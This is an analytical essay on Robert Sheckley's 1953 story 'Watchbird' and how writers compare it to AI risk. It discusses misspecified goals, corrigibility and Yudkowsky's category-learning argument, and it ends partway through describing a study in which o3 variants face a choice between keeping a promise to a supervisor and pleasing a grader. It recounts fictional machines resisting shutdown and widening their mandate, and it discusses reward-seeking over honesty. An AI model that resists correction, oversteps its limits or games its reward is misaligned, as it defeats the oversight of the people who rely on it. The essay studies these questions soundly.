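# Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" in discussions of AI risk: who cites it, for what, and whether the comparison holds

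## What happens in "Watchbird"

Robert Sheckley's "Watchbird" is a 1953 American science fiction story about flying machines that a government deploys to prevent murder. The machines learn as they work and keep broadening the meaning of "murder" until farming, fishing and surgery stop. Later writers have read the story as being about artificial intelligence (AI).

Sheckley (1928–2005), a New Yorker, published his first story in 1952 and wrote short fiction quickly through the 1950s, much of it for *Galaxy Science Fiction*. His entry in the SF Encyclopedia calls the work of that decade almost certainly his best known and praises its "mordant humour and sudden plot reversals".

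### Publication

*Galaxy* published "Watchbird" in February 1953, with illustrations by Ed Emshwiller. Frederik Pohl included it in the anthology *Shadow of Tomorrow* the same year, and Sheckley's collection *Notions: Unlimited* reprinted it in 1960, according to Author Wars' bibliographic page *Watchbird*. Pulphouse Publishing issued the story as a separate book in 1990. New York Review Books included it in the 2012 selection *Store of the Worlds*, whose contents are listed in GRPL's library record *Store of the worlds*. The magazine text is free online at Project Gutenberg, where *Watchbird by Robert Sheckley*, dated August 2009, lists the story as public domain in the United States.

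"Watchbird" is in the British edition of Sheckley's first collection, *Untouched by Human Hands*, but not the American one. Ballantine's New York edition of 1954 has thirteen other stories. For the London edition of 1955, Michael Joseph replaced "The King's Wishes" and "The Demons" with "Watchbird" and "Hands Off", according to Author Wars' *Untouched by Human Hands*. The review site SFF Remembrance places "Watchbird" in the collection, which is true only of the British edition.

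### The machine and its five conditions

The story opens at a meeting of the seven companies that hold government contracts to make watchbirds. An official tells them that the President, with the consent of Congress, has created a watchbird division for every city and town. Each company will have a monopoly on supplying one of seven areas, an arrangement modeled on the telephone service.

A police captain explains to his men where the machines came from, using what he half remembers from the Sunday supplements. Criminologists found that people about to commit murder give off an unusual brain wave and that their glands behave oddly too. The scientists built a detector, but it was too big to move. A smaller version went into police stations, but its warnings came too late for anyone to reach the scene. So the designers made it fly and equipped it to stop the attacker with an electric shock.

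But some murderers show none of these signs. A watchbird that relied on the signs alone would stop an estimated 70 per cent of murders. To catch the rest, the engineers added learning circuits, which let a watchbird find new definitions of murder and act on them. Each watchbird immediately sends what it learns to all the others.

Macintyre, chief engineer to a manufacturer named Gelsen, lists what the circuits contain:

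1. The watchbird has a purpose, which is to stop living organisms from committing murder.
2. Murder is violence that one living organism does to another by "breaking, mangling, maltreating or otherwise stopping" its functions.
3. Certain chemical and electrical changes make most murderers detectable.
4. Some living organisms commit murder without showing those changes.
5. Data applicable to the definition of murder in condition two make these others detectable.

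The first three conditions cover routine work, and the last two are for the learning circuits. When the bodily signs are missing, a watchbird has to judge an act by its resemblance to what it already knows of murder. Its definition refers only to living organisms, never specifically to human beings, and makes no exception for law, food or medicine. Macintyre considers the arrangement foolproof.

### How "murder" widens

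A watchbird can handle the first case without learning anything first. A panicking thief named Dinelli points a gun at a grocer, who keeps walking towards him. The watchbird detects Dinelli's brain wave and glandular signs, matches them with its stored data, and knocks him flat before he can shoot straight. It also learns several new facts about murder.

Roger Greco, a hired killer, is harder to detect because he feels nothing about his work and so gives off no signs. The watchbird extrapolates from data the network has gathered and concludes that he means to kill. It knocks him down twice, but he keeps trying to aim, and the next shock kills him. So far the learning circuits have done what their designers wanted. Violent crime falls by half and then falls again, and Gelsen is ready to admit he was wrong to doubt the machines.

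Then a watchbird stuns a slaughterhouse worker, because its definition of murder covers killing any living organism, including an animal. Gelsen quickly works this out and is not much troubled. He thinks the packers can mechanise their slaughtering and the circuits may need a little adjustment. Soon afterwards a watchbird gets into a prison and stops an execution, knocking down the warden and two guards. One guard shouts that this isn't murder, but the electric chair stops the functions of a living organism, and the definition makes no exception for court-ordered executions.

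The watchbirds next strike down a farmer who raises a whip to a stubborn horse. The whip wouldn't kill the horse, but their definition of murder covers maltreating as well as killing, and they now try to prevent any violence to an organism. They stop a deer hunter, and they stop fishermen, one of whom telephones Gelsen to complain that his family is starving. When Gelsen asks why the watchbirds bother with fish, Macintyre explains that the reasoning is the same as for cattle. Fish are living organisms too, and only people think that killing them isn't murder.

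The watchbirds then drop any remaining limit on what counts as a living organism. An old man stalks a fly with a rolled newspaper, and a watchbird gives him a mild shock to save the fly. The shock kills him because he has a weak heart.

The watchbirds then add themselves to the list of things they protect. Staff at Monroe, one of the companies, have begun switching their machines off, and the rest of the network detects the loss. Gelsen later works out the watchbirds' reasoning. A watchbird carries on most of the functions of a living organism, and nobody has ever told it that it isn't one, so it counts switching it off as murder.

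A watchbird drives a surgeon back from the operating table as he begins an incision, because it treats any cutting into a body as violence to a living organism. The patient dies while the watchbird stands guard. On a roadside, another watchbird knocks a tired driver named Jackson away from the key when he reaches to turn off the ignition. It reasons that the car is alive because it is made of metal and runs, as watchbirds do, so stopping the engine would stop an organism. Watchbirds protect radios in the same way. They eventually decide that the Earth is alive and stop farmers from ploughing it. They also prevent harvests, because grain and potatoes are living organisms.

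### The failed shutdown and the turn to killing

The order to shut down the watchbirds comes by telephone from Washington while the complaints are still about fishing. Shutting them down is slow because they have no central control. Each one can be switched off only when it returns to its factory for a weekly checkup. Monroe switches off about a quarter of its machines this way.

By the time Gelsen's own staff try to switch the watchbirds off, the network has concluded that switching one off is killing it. A watchbird knocks the senior control engineer unconscious in the repair room. Gelsen calls this ridiculous, saying the machines have no sense of self-preservation. The watchbirds then stop coming in for repair. They still have a built-in order to return, but the order to preserve life is stronger, and it now covers their own lives. Macintyre estimates that without maintenance they will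 wear out in six months to a year, and Gelsen asks what people are going to eat in the meantime.

Up to this point most of the shocks have been meant to stun, but the original directives allow a watchbird to kill a murderer if all other means fail. The watchbirds count a geometric increase in murders since they went into service, because each new definition turns more ordinary acts into murders. They take the increase as proof that stunning has failed and begin to shock to kill.

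Murders of humans rise too, by 50 per cent according to the police captain, and one of his officers attributes this to the watchbirds being busy with cars and spiders. There are only some thousands of watchbirds for a whole country of wolves, rabbits, weeds and farmers, so they strike erratically. One kills a butterfly for what it is doing to a rose. People learn what to avoid, and cattle starve in the Chicago stockyards because nobody dares to cut hay. The watchbirds respond only to acts, so they do nothing about starvation that results from people failing to act.

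### The Hawks

Macintyre gets the idea for a solution from Australia, where a germ that attacked only rabbits had nearly wiped them out. He and the other companies' engineers design a predator for watchbirds, the Hawk. It is faster, stronger and better armoured than a watchbird, and has its own learning circuits, specialised for hunting. The companies include no circuits to restrict it and reject remote control as too slow.

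Gelsen alone objects at the meeting that approves the plan. He agrees that the Hawks will work, but expects them to do more harm than the watchbirds, and he proposes letting the watchbirds run down by themselves. The government representative replies that refusing to build Hawks will be treason, so Gelsen builds them.

The Hawks destroy 72 watchbirds on one day and 50 on the next, as the surviving watchbirds learn to take cover. Macintyre is sure the numbers will recover, because the Hawks learn faster. Gelsen asks him what the Hawks will hunt when the watchbirds are gone, and he has no answer. In the last lines a Hawk, whose only function is to kill one metallic type of living organism, discovers there are other types, "Which had to be murdered."

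### What Gelsen and Macintyre believe

Gelsen handles costs and production, and admits he knows only generally what is in the circuits. He believed in the watchbirds at first, but by the opening scene he suspects that such an old problem cannot have such an easy solution. He objects to the learning circuits in particular, because he thinks a machine should not make decisions that rightfully belong to people. The government representative reminds him that he himself testified that the watchbirds would not be fully efficient without learning. The representative adds that there is no other way to stop a murderer before he strikes, and that it would be unfair to let innocent people die for a philosophical scruple. Gelsen unhappily gives in.

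Macintyre has worked on watchbirds for six years and has never felt the need to have an attitude toward them. When Gelsen, his employer, raises the danger of machine thinking, Macintyre assumes he is afraid that machines will wake up and decide to rule the world. He answers that this would take consciousness or volition, and a watchbird has neither. He points out that a calculator at M.I.T. is far more complex and is not conscious. He says a watchbird responds to certain stimuli with certain operations, so it is no more dangerous than a car or a thermometer. He even counts its lack of feeling as a safeguard, since nobody can bribe or drug it. But Gelsen is worried that the watchbirds can act on what they learn and that no one is monitoring them. Macintyre replies only that the machines cannot stop every murder without learning.

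Nothing in the plot refutes Macintyre's claim that the watchbirds are not conscious. Sheckley playfully writes that a damaged watchbird responds "gallantly", but the narrator states outright that the machines are not conscious and have neither hope nor fear. They do damage anyway, so Macintyre was wrong to infer that they were not dangerous because they were not conscious.

After many complaints come in, he now says that everyone had wrongly assumed the watchbirds would think as people do. The makers should have qualified the conditions, he says, by telling the machines that some things that look like murder are not. He thinks he can design a restricting circuit to do this. Gelsen doubts that anyone could write the qualifications, because they would first have to know exactly what murder is, and why, and people who knew that would not need watchbirds. The circuit never arrives, so the story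 doesn't settle the argument.

Gelsen ends with the broader view that people cannot cure human problems by mechanical means. He would still use machines, but not as "judges and teachers and fathers". He leaves the meeting unsure of this and wondering whether he knew what he meant. By the last scene he has made up his mind, and he blames himself and everyone else for giving a machine a job that was their own responsibility. He tells Macintyre that he does not hold him responsible.

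### Four terms from AI research

The comparison between the story and real AI systems uses four terms. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend; the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A misspecified goal is a stated goal that differs from what the people who set it wanted, so a system can do harm by pursuing it faithfully. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps achieve another goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives self-preservation as perhaps the most obvious example, since an agent that no longer exists cannot complete a task such as fetching coffee. Corrigibility is a system's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares,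 Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines it as cooperation with what the system's creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though rational agents have default incentives to resist.

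## Who has cited the story, and to show what

Most people who have discussed "Watchbird" as a story about AI or runaway machines are science fiction reviewers and bloggers. One wrote for an AI publication. Their pieces are mostly short, and none is alignment research. The writers use the story to make several different points, and some get its details wrong in ways that affect their point.

### A forecast of today's AI

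*A 1953 Sci-Fi Story Predicted Today's Hottest AI Topics*, an undated article by Yasameen Thaer on the online AI publication Towards AI, makes the most direct claim about present-day AI. Thaer, who read the story in Sheckley's collection *Untouched by Human Hands*, considers it highly relevant to generative AI, which produces text and images. Thaer is more hesitant about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a person at most intellectual tasks, and is not sure anyone will ever build one. The article opens with Gelsen's plea to the other manufacturers to admit their mistake and stop using machines as judges.

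Saying that "Watchbird" predicted generative AI overstates the resemblance. The watchbirds don't write, talk or answer questions, and they find murderers partly by smelling their glands. Any resemblance is in how they go wrong and how readily people trust them.

Jesse Willis, who reviewed the story for SFFaudio, a website about science fiction audiobooks, rejects the idea that it is a forecast. He calls it "nothing like plausible" and can't imagine that Horace Gold, the editor of *Galaxy*, accepted it as a logical extrapolation of where technology was going.

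### A definition that is too broad

Willis's undated review for SFFaudio links to a recording from May 2010, so it can't be older than that. It introduces the watchbird as a new policing tool, but its main argument is about words. Willis takes the story's thesis to be that "Denotation is at the heart of human conflict", denotation being what a word refers to. On this reading, Sheckley is asking how a killing differs from a murder, and the watchbirds show that people use both words without having settled the answer.

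Willis then compares the watchbirds with the MQ-9 Reaper, a military drone that carries Hellfire missiles. Willis argues that such a machine can already strike any target, so Sheckley's concern was what motivates its use, not the technology. Willis would like people who seek to govern to read "Watchbird" as they might read George Orwell's *Animal Farm* and *1984*, but doubts that they will. Orwell's images of tyranny are simple, and a story about how little we understand our own words is harder to popularize.

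Sheckley's text supports this reading well. A prison guard shouts at a watchbird that an execution isn't murder. Macintyre says of fish, "We just don't think that killing them is murder." When Macintyre says they ought to have qualified the conditions, Gelsen replies that they would first have to know what murder is. But Willis goes too far in saying that the technology was never the issue. Gelsen's first objection is to one component, the learning circuits, and he objects to the Hawks because they too control themselves.

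Gary Pullman examines the definition more closely in *The Three Lessons of the Watchbirds and the Hawks*, posted on 29 July 2020 on a blog about writing horror fiction. He compares the engineers' definition of murder with a traditional one, "the unlawful premeditated killing of one human being by another", and finds two faults. The wording is odd, because killers seldom "break" or "mangle" anyone. The more serious fault is that the engineers wrote "living organism" where the traditional definition has "human being". Pullman thinks Sheckley set up much of the later conflict with that choice of words.

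That is right about many of the incidents. The definition already covered cattle, deer and fish before the first watchbird flew, so the slaughterhouse worker, the hunter and the fishermen were already at risk. But Pullman doesn't attribute everything to the original wording. The watchbirds also revise what counts as a living organism, and they protect cars and radios only after such revisions.

Pullman also takes the story to show that the people who built the watchbirds rank living things, with humans at the top, and that the machines can't grasp this ranking. Pullman writes that a person who equated a maggot with a man would be mad, and that machines would be mad by that measure if they were human. Sheckley's narrator does say that a blade of grass and a President matter equally to a watchbird. But nobody in the story makes Pullman's case for human superiority, which rests on art, science,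 memory and "a spark of the divine". The narrator comes nearest in remarking that all life depends on "carefully balanced murders", but that is a point about ecology and would hold even if no species ranked above another.

### Learning, and consequences nobody intended

The review *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, on a University of Sydney blog, presents the story as a cautionary tale about using AI to solve human problems. The reviewer attributes the catastrophe to the watchbirds' capacity to learn, combined with "their absolute literal-mindedness". The post is unsigned, and it mentions a film from 2025, so it is recent.

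The reviewer then turns to government, joking that the one law everybody obeys is the law of unintended consequences. When a government makes a law, the reaction will be larger than the law and will go in several directions at once, with some people complaining that the law does too much and others that it does too little. The reviewer has used another Sheckley book, *The Status Civilization*, to teach Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, and reads "Watchbird" in a similar spirit, as a story about public policy whose moral is to be careful what you wish for. The reviewer finds it far more cogent than what commentators now say about AI.

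Literal-mindedness explains some parts of the plot better than others. When a watchbird stops a farmer from whipping a horse, it is applying the word "maltreating" as written. But a watchbird protects a car because it has concluded that cars are alive, which nothing in the engineers' wording required.

SFF Remembrance describes the story accurately and puts more weight on the network. The watchbirds share what they learn without human control, so when one expands the definition of murder, they all do, in ways their makers did not anticipate. The reviewer also notes that the watchbirds come close to sentience without reaching it, and takes this as a twist on the stock plot in which a robot magically becomes self-aware.

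The same reviewer doubts that the story carries much of a message beyond a general warning about hubris and about inventors who ignore consequences. The reviewer finds it hard to tell what Sheckley is for or against, to the point where the satire can look like nihilism. The reviewer approves when the watchbirds stop an execution, but not when they later stop an operation, and guesses that Sheckley was probably against the death penalty, though the story doesn't settle it. The ending also follows a formula, since a short-term solution likewise seems set to cause a bigger problem in Sheckley's earlier story "The Leech". This is a reason for caution in citing "Watchbird" for a definite thesis about AI, because part of the story's shape comes from a comic writer's habits.

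The book-cataloguing site LibraryThing has three short reader reviews of Sheckley's story. One compares it to the cane toad, which Australians imported to eat the beetles in their sugar cane and which then became a pest itself. The reader treats murder as the first pest and the watchbird as the second. The comparison fits the Hawks at least as well. Macintyre modelled them on the germ Australia used against rabbits, which he regards as a success, and the cane toad is in effect a counterexample from the same country.

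Another LibraryThing reviewer admires Sheckley for understanding that people can't create AI directly, and that machines will get smart if they have the capacity to learn. The reviewer then asks whether either the men or the machines in the story are clever, or wise. This is a generous reading of the engineering, since the designers added learning to catch the murderers their detector missed, not to make an intelligent machine.

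### Handing moral decisions to machines

Several writers think the mistake was letting machines make moral judgments at all, whatever definition they were given. The third LibraryThing reviewer says Sheckley's story is about "what happens when we let machines decide right and wrong", and thinks it more relevant in an age of surveillance and drone warfare. A publisher's description on the same page similarly presents the story as being about artificial intelligence and the questions that come with giving it the power to tell right from wrong.

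The second of the three lessons Pullman draws is that machines can judge life only from the point of view of their programming, because they have no emotions and no centuries of human experience behind them. He adds that people who forget this will build guardians that themselves need policing. This agrees with Gelsen's last remark, that the trouble comes from giving a machine a job that was people's own responsibility.

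But Pullman wrongly credits the narrator with the supporting quotation, about putting a human problem into the hands of a machine. The government representative says it when he answers Gelsen's objection to the learning circuits. He says it is sad that they must do this, but he is arguing for the watchbirds. Crediting the line to the narrator makes it read as a verdict against them.

### Where the summaries depart from the text

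There are other slips of this kind. The table sets the ones that matter most against Sheckley's text.

| Writer | Summary | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Thaer | The core mission is to protect all living organisms. | The purpose is to stop living organisms from committing murder. The watchbirds "set themselves the task" of protecting all living things later. |
| Pullman | The watchbirds are conscious. | Macintyre denies it, and the narrator describes them as "Without consciousness". |
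| Pullman | The Hawks turn to human prey after killing most of the watchbirds. | The reported kills are 122 in two days, out of thousands. The last lines refer to "other types of living organisms" and leave the reader to think of humans. |
| *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley* | The watchbirds learn because nobody could program them for every eventuality. | They learn because some murderers give off no bodily signs, and without learning the machines would stop only about 70 per cent of murders. |
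| SFF Remembrance | The watchbirds at first try to prevent only the murder of humans. | Their first cases involve humans, but the built-in definition covers any living organism. |

Thaer's version of the mission changes the story, though the mistake is easy to make because the definition of murder refers to living organisms and the watchbirds end up protecting all of them. If the makers had told the watchbirds to protect every living thing, the machines would simply be carrying out a foolish order and would have little to learn. It would also be hard to explain why they let cattle starve in the stockyards.

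The Sydney reviewer explains the learning circuits by saying that no programmer can foresee everything, which makes learning look unavoidable. But the manufacturers in the story could have settled for a simpler watchbird, without learning circuits, that missed some murders. Gelsen's objection at the first meeting makes sense only because that simpler machine was possible.

Pullman's mistake about consciousness most affects how the story reads as a comment on AI. A reader who believes the watchbirds are conscious will miss that Macintyre was right to say they aren't but wrong about the danger. The mistake doesn't affect Pullman's argument about the definition of murder.

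### Lists of AI fiction

People who use fiction to explain AI risk tend to choose stories other than "Watchbird." AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to the subject, has an article on stories that illustrate misalignment, but "Watchbird" is not among its examples. The article was also posted on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed AI risk.

The article begins with King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, literal genies and some golems of Jewish tradition. It uses these literal-genie stories, in which a wish is granted as worded and not as meant, to show how hard it is to state what people value. It then discusses Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, where three built-in laws fail to guarantee a good outcome. In "Liar!", for example, a robot must not harm people but can only choose between hurting someone with the truth and hurting them by withholding it. The article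 cites films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Ex Machina* and *The Terminator* as examples of machines that come into conflict with their makers. A discussion in the comments adds *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, in which two defence computers conspire to take over.

"Watchbird" would have fit easily in this article. The Sydney reviewer says its moral is to be careful what you wish for, the same moral AISafety.info draws from Midas and the genies. The story also resembles the Asimov stories in that its engineers write a short list of conditions they believe is foolproof.

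Searches of LessWrong in December 2026 found no post or comment that names the story. This is only weak evidence that nobody there has discussed it, because search engines miss old comment threads and someone may have described the plot without giving the title.

Academic writers have their own selection. Sergeev and Sergeeva (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and humans*, a Russian article that draws on the AI theorists Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, sort fictional AIs into five models by how they relate to people:

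- An entirely friendly AI, as in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*.
- A friendly AI with built-in ethical limits, as in *I, Robot*.
- A neutral AI with little interest in human affairs, as in Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*.
- An AI whose own goals diverge from humanity's and which is therefore potentially hostile, as in *2001*.
- An openly hostile AI, as in *The Terminator*.

They do not mention Sheckley, although "Watchbird" would have helped them at one point. They note that neither Asimov's robots nor Multivac, the giant computer that runs society in some of his other stories, evolves as rapidly as modern theorists expect AI to. Like Asimov's robots, the watchbirds have built-in limits, but they change within weeks.

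Yu (2026), in *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, scores well-known stories against how AI developed, looking at how each story's AI is made, what it can do and how people use it. The top five are Ted Chiang's *The Lifecycle of Software Objects*, Ken Liu's "50 Things Every AI Working with Humans Should Know", Kim Stanley Robinson's *Aurora*, Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* and William Hertling's *Avogadro Corp*. Chiang's story ranks first for describing the work of teaching, maintaining and selling AI. James Yu, like Willis, doesn't think prediction is what makes science fiction interesting, and is more curious about what life would be like in a given future.

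### Why the story may be missing

Nobody appears to have explained the omission, so any reason is conjecture. The most likely one is that too few people know the story. Only 35 LibraryThing members have catalogued it as a separate work, though others will own it in a collection. Lists of this kind favour what is already famous. *Fiction relevant to AI futurism*, AI Impacts' collection for people who think about the future of AI, includes works of mainstream entertainment "either because they were prominent or recommended to us". AI Impacts gathered recommendations through requests on social media, so a story that isn't prominent can get in only if somebody remembers it.

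The text of "Watchbird" is free online, so access can't be the obstacle to citing it. Project Gutenberg's page for the story showed 692 downloads over 30 days in May 2026. SFFaudio also lists several adaptations, including radio versions from the United States in 1953 and South Africa in 1968, a version in an American audio series in 2000, and an episode of the television series *Masters of Science Fiction*. None of these gave the public an image as familiar as HAL, the computer in *2001*, or the Terminator.

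Other stories may also make the same point more briefly. A writer who wants to show that a wish can go wrong can mention Midas in one sentence, because readers know the tale, but would need a paragraph to explain the watchbirds. The classifications that list-makers use may also contribute. Sergeev and Sergeeva ask how friendly an AI is towards people, and a watchbird has no feelings about people. Yu gives points for language, creative work and a believable business, and the watchbirds offer little of the first two.

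Some writers on AI risk are also wary of relying on fiction. AISafety.info advises readers to treat comparisons to fiction as illustrations, not arguments, because the exact scenarios in stories are unlikely and some dangerous scenarios would make dull stories. A writer who takes that advice has little reason to look for a lesser-known example from 1953.

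## Does the story show how a learned goal goes wrong?

Reviewers who connect "Watchbird" with AI seldom spell out the comparison. As a case of a misspecified goal, it rests on four premises:

1. The makers gave the watchbirds an imperfect definition of murder.
2. The watchbirds extended the definition by learning.
3. Nothing tied the extensions to what people mean by murder.
4. The watchbirds therefore did harm by pursuing their goal competently.

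### Checking the premises against the text

Macintyre concedes the first premise when the fishermen start to telephone. The second also holds, since Sheckley writes that "Loosely defined abstractions were extended, acted upon and re-extended." But Macintyre doesn't distinguish between two things the learning circuits do. They let a watchbird recognise that Greco is about to shoot, even without the usual signs of murder, and they also change what it counts as a victim, so that it protects a car from its driver. To catch killers like Greco, Macintyre only needed watchbirds that were better at recognising murder, yet he tells Gelsen that a watchbird has to "search out new definitions of murder".

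The third premise holds too. People object on the spot. A guard shouts that an execution isn't murder, and Jackson tells a watchbird that his car isn't alive. But the watchbirds aren't built to treat human objections as evidence about the definition of murder. They learn only from their own observations and from one another, so a mistaken extension of the definition spreads and nobody can correct it. At the weekly checkups, the engineers could have inspected what the machines had learned, but the story mentions only repairs.

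The fourth premise is half true. The watchbirds sense and strike very well, but some of their reasoning is poor, as when one concludes that a car is alive because it is metal and runs. They also overlook their own killings. Once they count themselves as living organisms, their lethal shocks meet their definition of murder, which is an act of violence by which one living organism stops the functions of another. Their directives let them kill a murderer as a last resort, but the definition contains no such exception. A more competent machine would have noticed the conflict. Because the story combines a bad goal with bad reasoning, a reader can't tell how much harm the goal would have done by itself.

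### Two separate faults

The engineers wrote a definition that was too broad, and the watchbirds then widened its categories. Writers on the story tend not to separate these two faults. The Sydney review, *Watchbird (1953) by Robert Sheckley*, blames learning and literal-mindedness together, and Pullman mentions both faults but doesn't ask which incidents each would cause alone.

Without the learning circuits, a watchbird would have acted only on brain waves and glandular signs, and nobody in the story suggests that a fisherman gives off a murderer's brain wave. The phrase "living organism" would then have had little effect. It became dangerous because the fifth condition requires the learning circuits to find hidden murderers using data that fit the definition.

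If the makers had instead kept the learning circuits and written "human being" in place of "living organism", the fishermen, the deer hunter, the slaughterhouse worker and the old man with the newspaper would have been spared. The change would not have saved the surgeon's patient or let the execution go ahead, because in both cases one person does violence to another. The traditional definition that Pullman prefers would allow both, since an incision isn't a killing and an execution isn't unlawful, but the machine would then have to know the law. Even with better wording, a machine that decides cars are organisms could later draw equally loose conclusions about what is human.

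### How learned categories miss their boundary

The stretching resembles a problem that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in *Magical Categories* (2008). In 2001, Bill Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would never make so crude a mistake.

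Yudkowsky answers that examples don't determine a category. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images. A category is any division of those images into members and non-members, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible categories. In a smaller, invented case, three yes-or-no features describe every object, which gives eight kinds of object and 2^8, or 256, ways to sort them. If a teacher labels four of the kinds, there are still 2^4, or 16, sortings that fit every label but differ on the other four. Which one a learner picks depends on its inductive bias, its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others, so it may not pick the one the teacher had in mind.

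He illustrates this with a story he says may not be true. Researchers train a neural network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. It then classifies another 100 photographs perfectly, but in the Pentagon's tests it does no better than chance. The tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. Gelsen is in a similar position when violent crime falls and he is ready to drop his doubts. The early successes involved gunmen and human victims, so he could learn almost nothing from them about how watchbirds would treat flies or cars.

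In one of Yudkowsky's examples, pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach an AI whether it was murder to switch off the life support of Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged woman. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the pictures would not reflect the considerations that matter in her case. New technology creates borderline cases, and people have to settle them by moral argument. The watchbird is another new borderline case, a machine that carries on most of the functions of a living organism. The watchbirds decide whether they count as living without any such argument, and then use themselves as the example when they judge cars.

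The comparison is limited because Yudkowsky's machine learns from cases that people have labelled, while the watchbirds start from a written definition and receive no labels. Sheckley's plot therefore gives no reason to think that labelled examples would also fail. That claim depends on Yudkowsky's own argument.

### How a wider definition led to lethal force

At first the watchbirds use lethal force only when stunning doesn't stop an attacker, as with Greco. Killing becomes their normal method because they misread a statistic. The table works through the mistake with small numbers. The changes in attacks on people follow the story, in which violent crime halves, halves again, and the homicide rate later rises to 50 per cent above its old level. The other figures are invented.

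| Stage | Whom or what the watchbirds protect | Attacks on people | Other acts they count | Total "murders" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | People, cattle and fish | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| 3 | People and all animals | 25 | 375 | 400 |
| 4 | People, animals, plants and machines | 150 | 650 | 800 |

The total doubles at each stage. The watchbirds compare 800 with 100, conclude that stunning has failed and start routinely giving lethal shocks. But the two totals use different definitions. Suppose that at stage 1 people were already fishing, swatting flies and switching off cars a combined 650 times. Under the stage 4 definition, the first total would have been 750, so the true rise would be only 50.

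Those 50 are all attacks on people, so the watchbirds really have become worse at their original job. If that is because cars and spiders keep them busy, stronger shocks would not give them more time to stop such attacks. Lethal force is the wrong remedy whether the count rises because the definition has widened or because the watchbirds are overstretched.

The process also sustains itself, because each incident gives the network new data, the watchbirds use the data to extend their definitions, and the wider definitions produce more incidents. No watchbird narrows a definition at any point in the story.

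### Gelsen's dilemma

Gelsen in effect replies to Macintyre that people can't qualify the conditions unless they know exactly what murder is, and that if they do know, they don't need watchbirds.

The story's own facts contradict the second half. The designers made the detector fly because police officers couldn't reach the scene in time, and a perfect definition of murder would not have got them there sooner. But Gelsen speaks of knowing "just why and what murder is", so he may mean that people who understood why murders happen could remove the causes. That is more plausible, although people often understand the cause of a problem and still can't remove it.

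The first half is harder to dismiss. A list of exceptions like the one Macintyre has in mind, covering fishing, slaughter, surgery and execution, would have prevented many of the incidents in the story. Yudkowsky would call this a bandaid, because a list can't include borderline cases that nobody has imagined yet. On the other hand, courts try people for murder every day without a complete theory of murder, and jury trials depend on the jurors' judgment. Schneier and Raghavan point out in *AIs as Modern Genies* (September 2026) that nobody has ever been able to specify human intentions fully, and that people use judgment to decide what is reasonable in a particular case.

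The story suggests a better dilemma than the one Gelsen states. An incomplete definition is tolerable when people, such as a jury, can decide the hard cases, but the watchbird is useful only because it acts before anyone could. The simpler model, without learning circuits, largely avoids this problem because it acts on bodily signs and never has to extend a definition, but it would miss 30 per cent of murders.

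### Understanding a value and adopting it

The main objection to the whole comparison is that watchbirds fail because they don't understand people. Current language models do much better, and can explain why fishing isn't murder and why a surgeon may cut a patient. Macintyre's mistake was to expect the watchbirds to "think as we do", and a model that has learned from very large amounts of human writing comes much closer to that.

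A broader version of the objection is older than these models. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, an essay that readers were debating in May 2015, Richard Loosemore attacks scenarios in which a superintelligent machine told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He argues that such a machine would know that its reasoning can fail, that its concepts are imprecise and that its programmers are protesting. To go ahead anyway, it would have to treat its conclusions as infallible while knowing that they are not. In his view, a machine that ignored such contradictions would have made similar blunders throughout its development and so would never have become superintelligent. He adds that designers could easily make the machine check its plans with the programmers before acting.

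The watchbirds have the fault that Loosemore describes, since they never question their conclusions and have no code to check them. But his argument doesn't make them implausible, because they aren't superintelligent and don't know they are fallible. They also didn't have to outwit anyone to gain power, because a government deployed them by the thousand. The story is therefore no evidence for the scenarios he attacks, which need a machine that is both extremely clever and extremely literal.

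A reader gave the standard reply in the comments on Loosemore's essay. Suppose programmers write a flawed definition of benevolence, which the reader calls B001, and build a machine to maximise it. The machine may realise that B001 isn't what people mean by benevolence, but it has no reason to care, because its goal is B001. Loosemore answered that his essay had already refuted this position. But the reader had found a gap in his argument. Knowing that it is fallible gives a machine a reason to check whether its plan really maximises B001, but not a reason to pursue something else. Designers could add checking code to supply that reason, but this would work only if they managed to make the machine care about the check.

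The same dispute resumed once language models could answer questions about human values. Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that the narrow problem of specifying what people want now looks easier. Chris Leong thought the stronger point was that OpenAI's GPT-4 generally follows the intent of a person's directions rather than their literal wording. Yudkowsky, in *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, which collects his side of these exchanges, replies that he always expected a superintelligence to predict human judgments well. He thinks the hard part is getting a value into a machine's preferences, and that getting it into the machine's predictions doesn't achieve this. The commenter TurnTrout asked how anyone knows that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them, and what that would even mean.

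### Models that side with their grader

One way to approach TurnTrout's question is to change what a model believes and see whose wishes it then follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) does this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model that had received no safety training. The versions came from different stages of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever scores well.

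The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing a task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have been less reliable, because a model may disbelieve the statement or recognise that it is being tested. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise.

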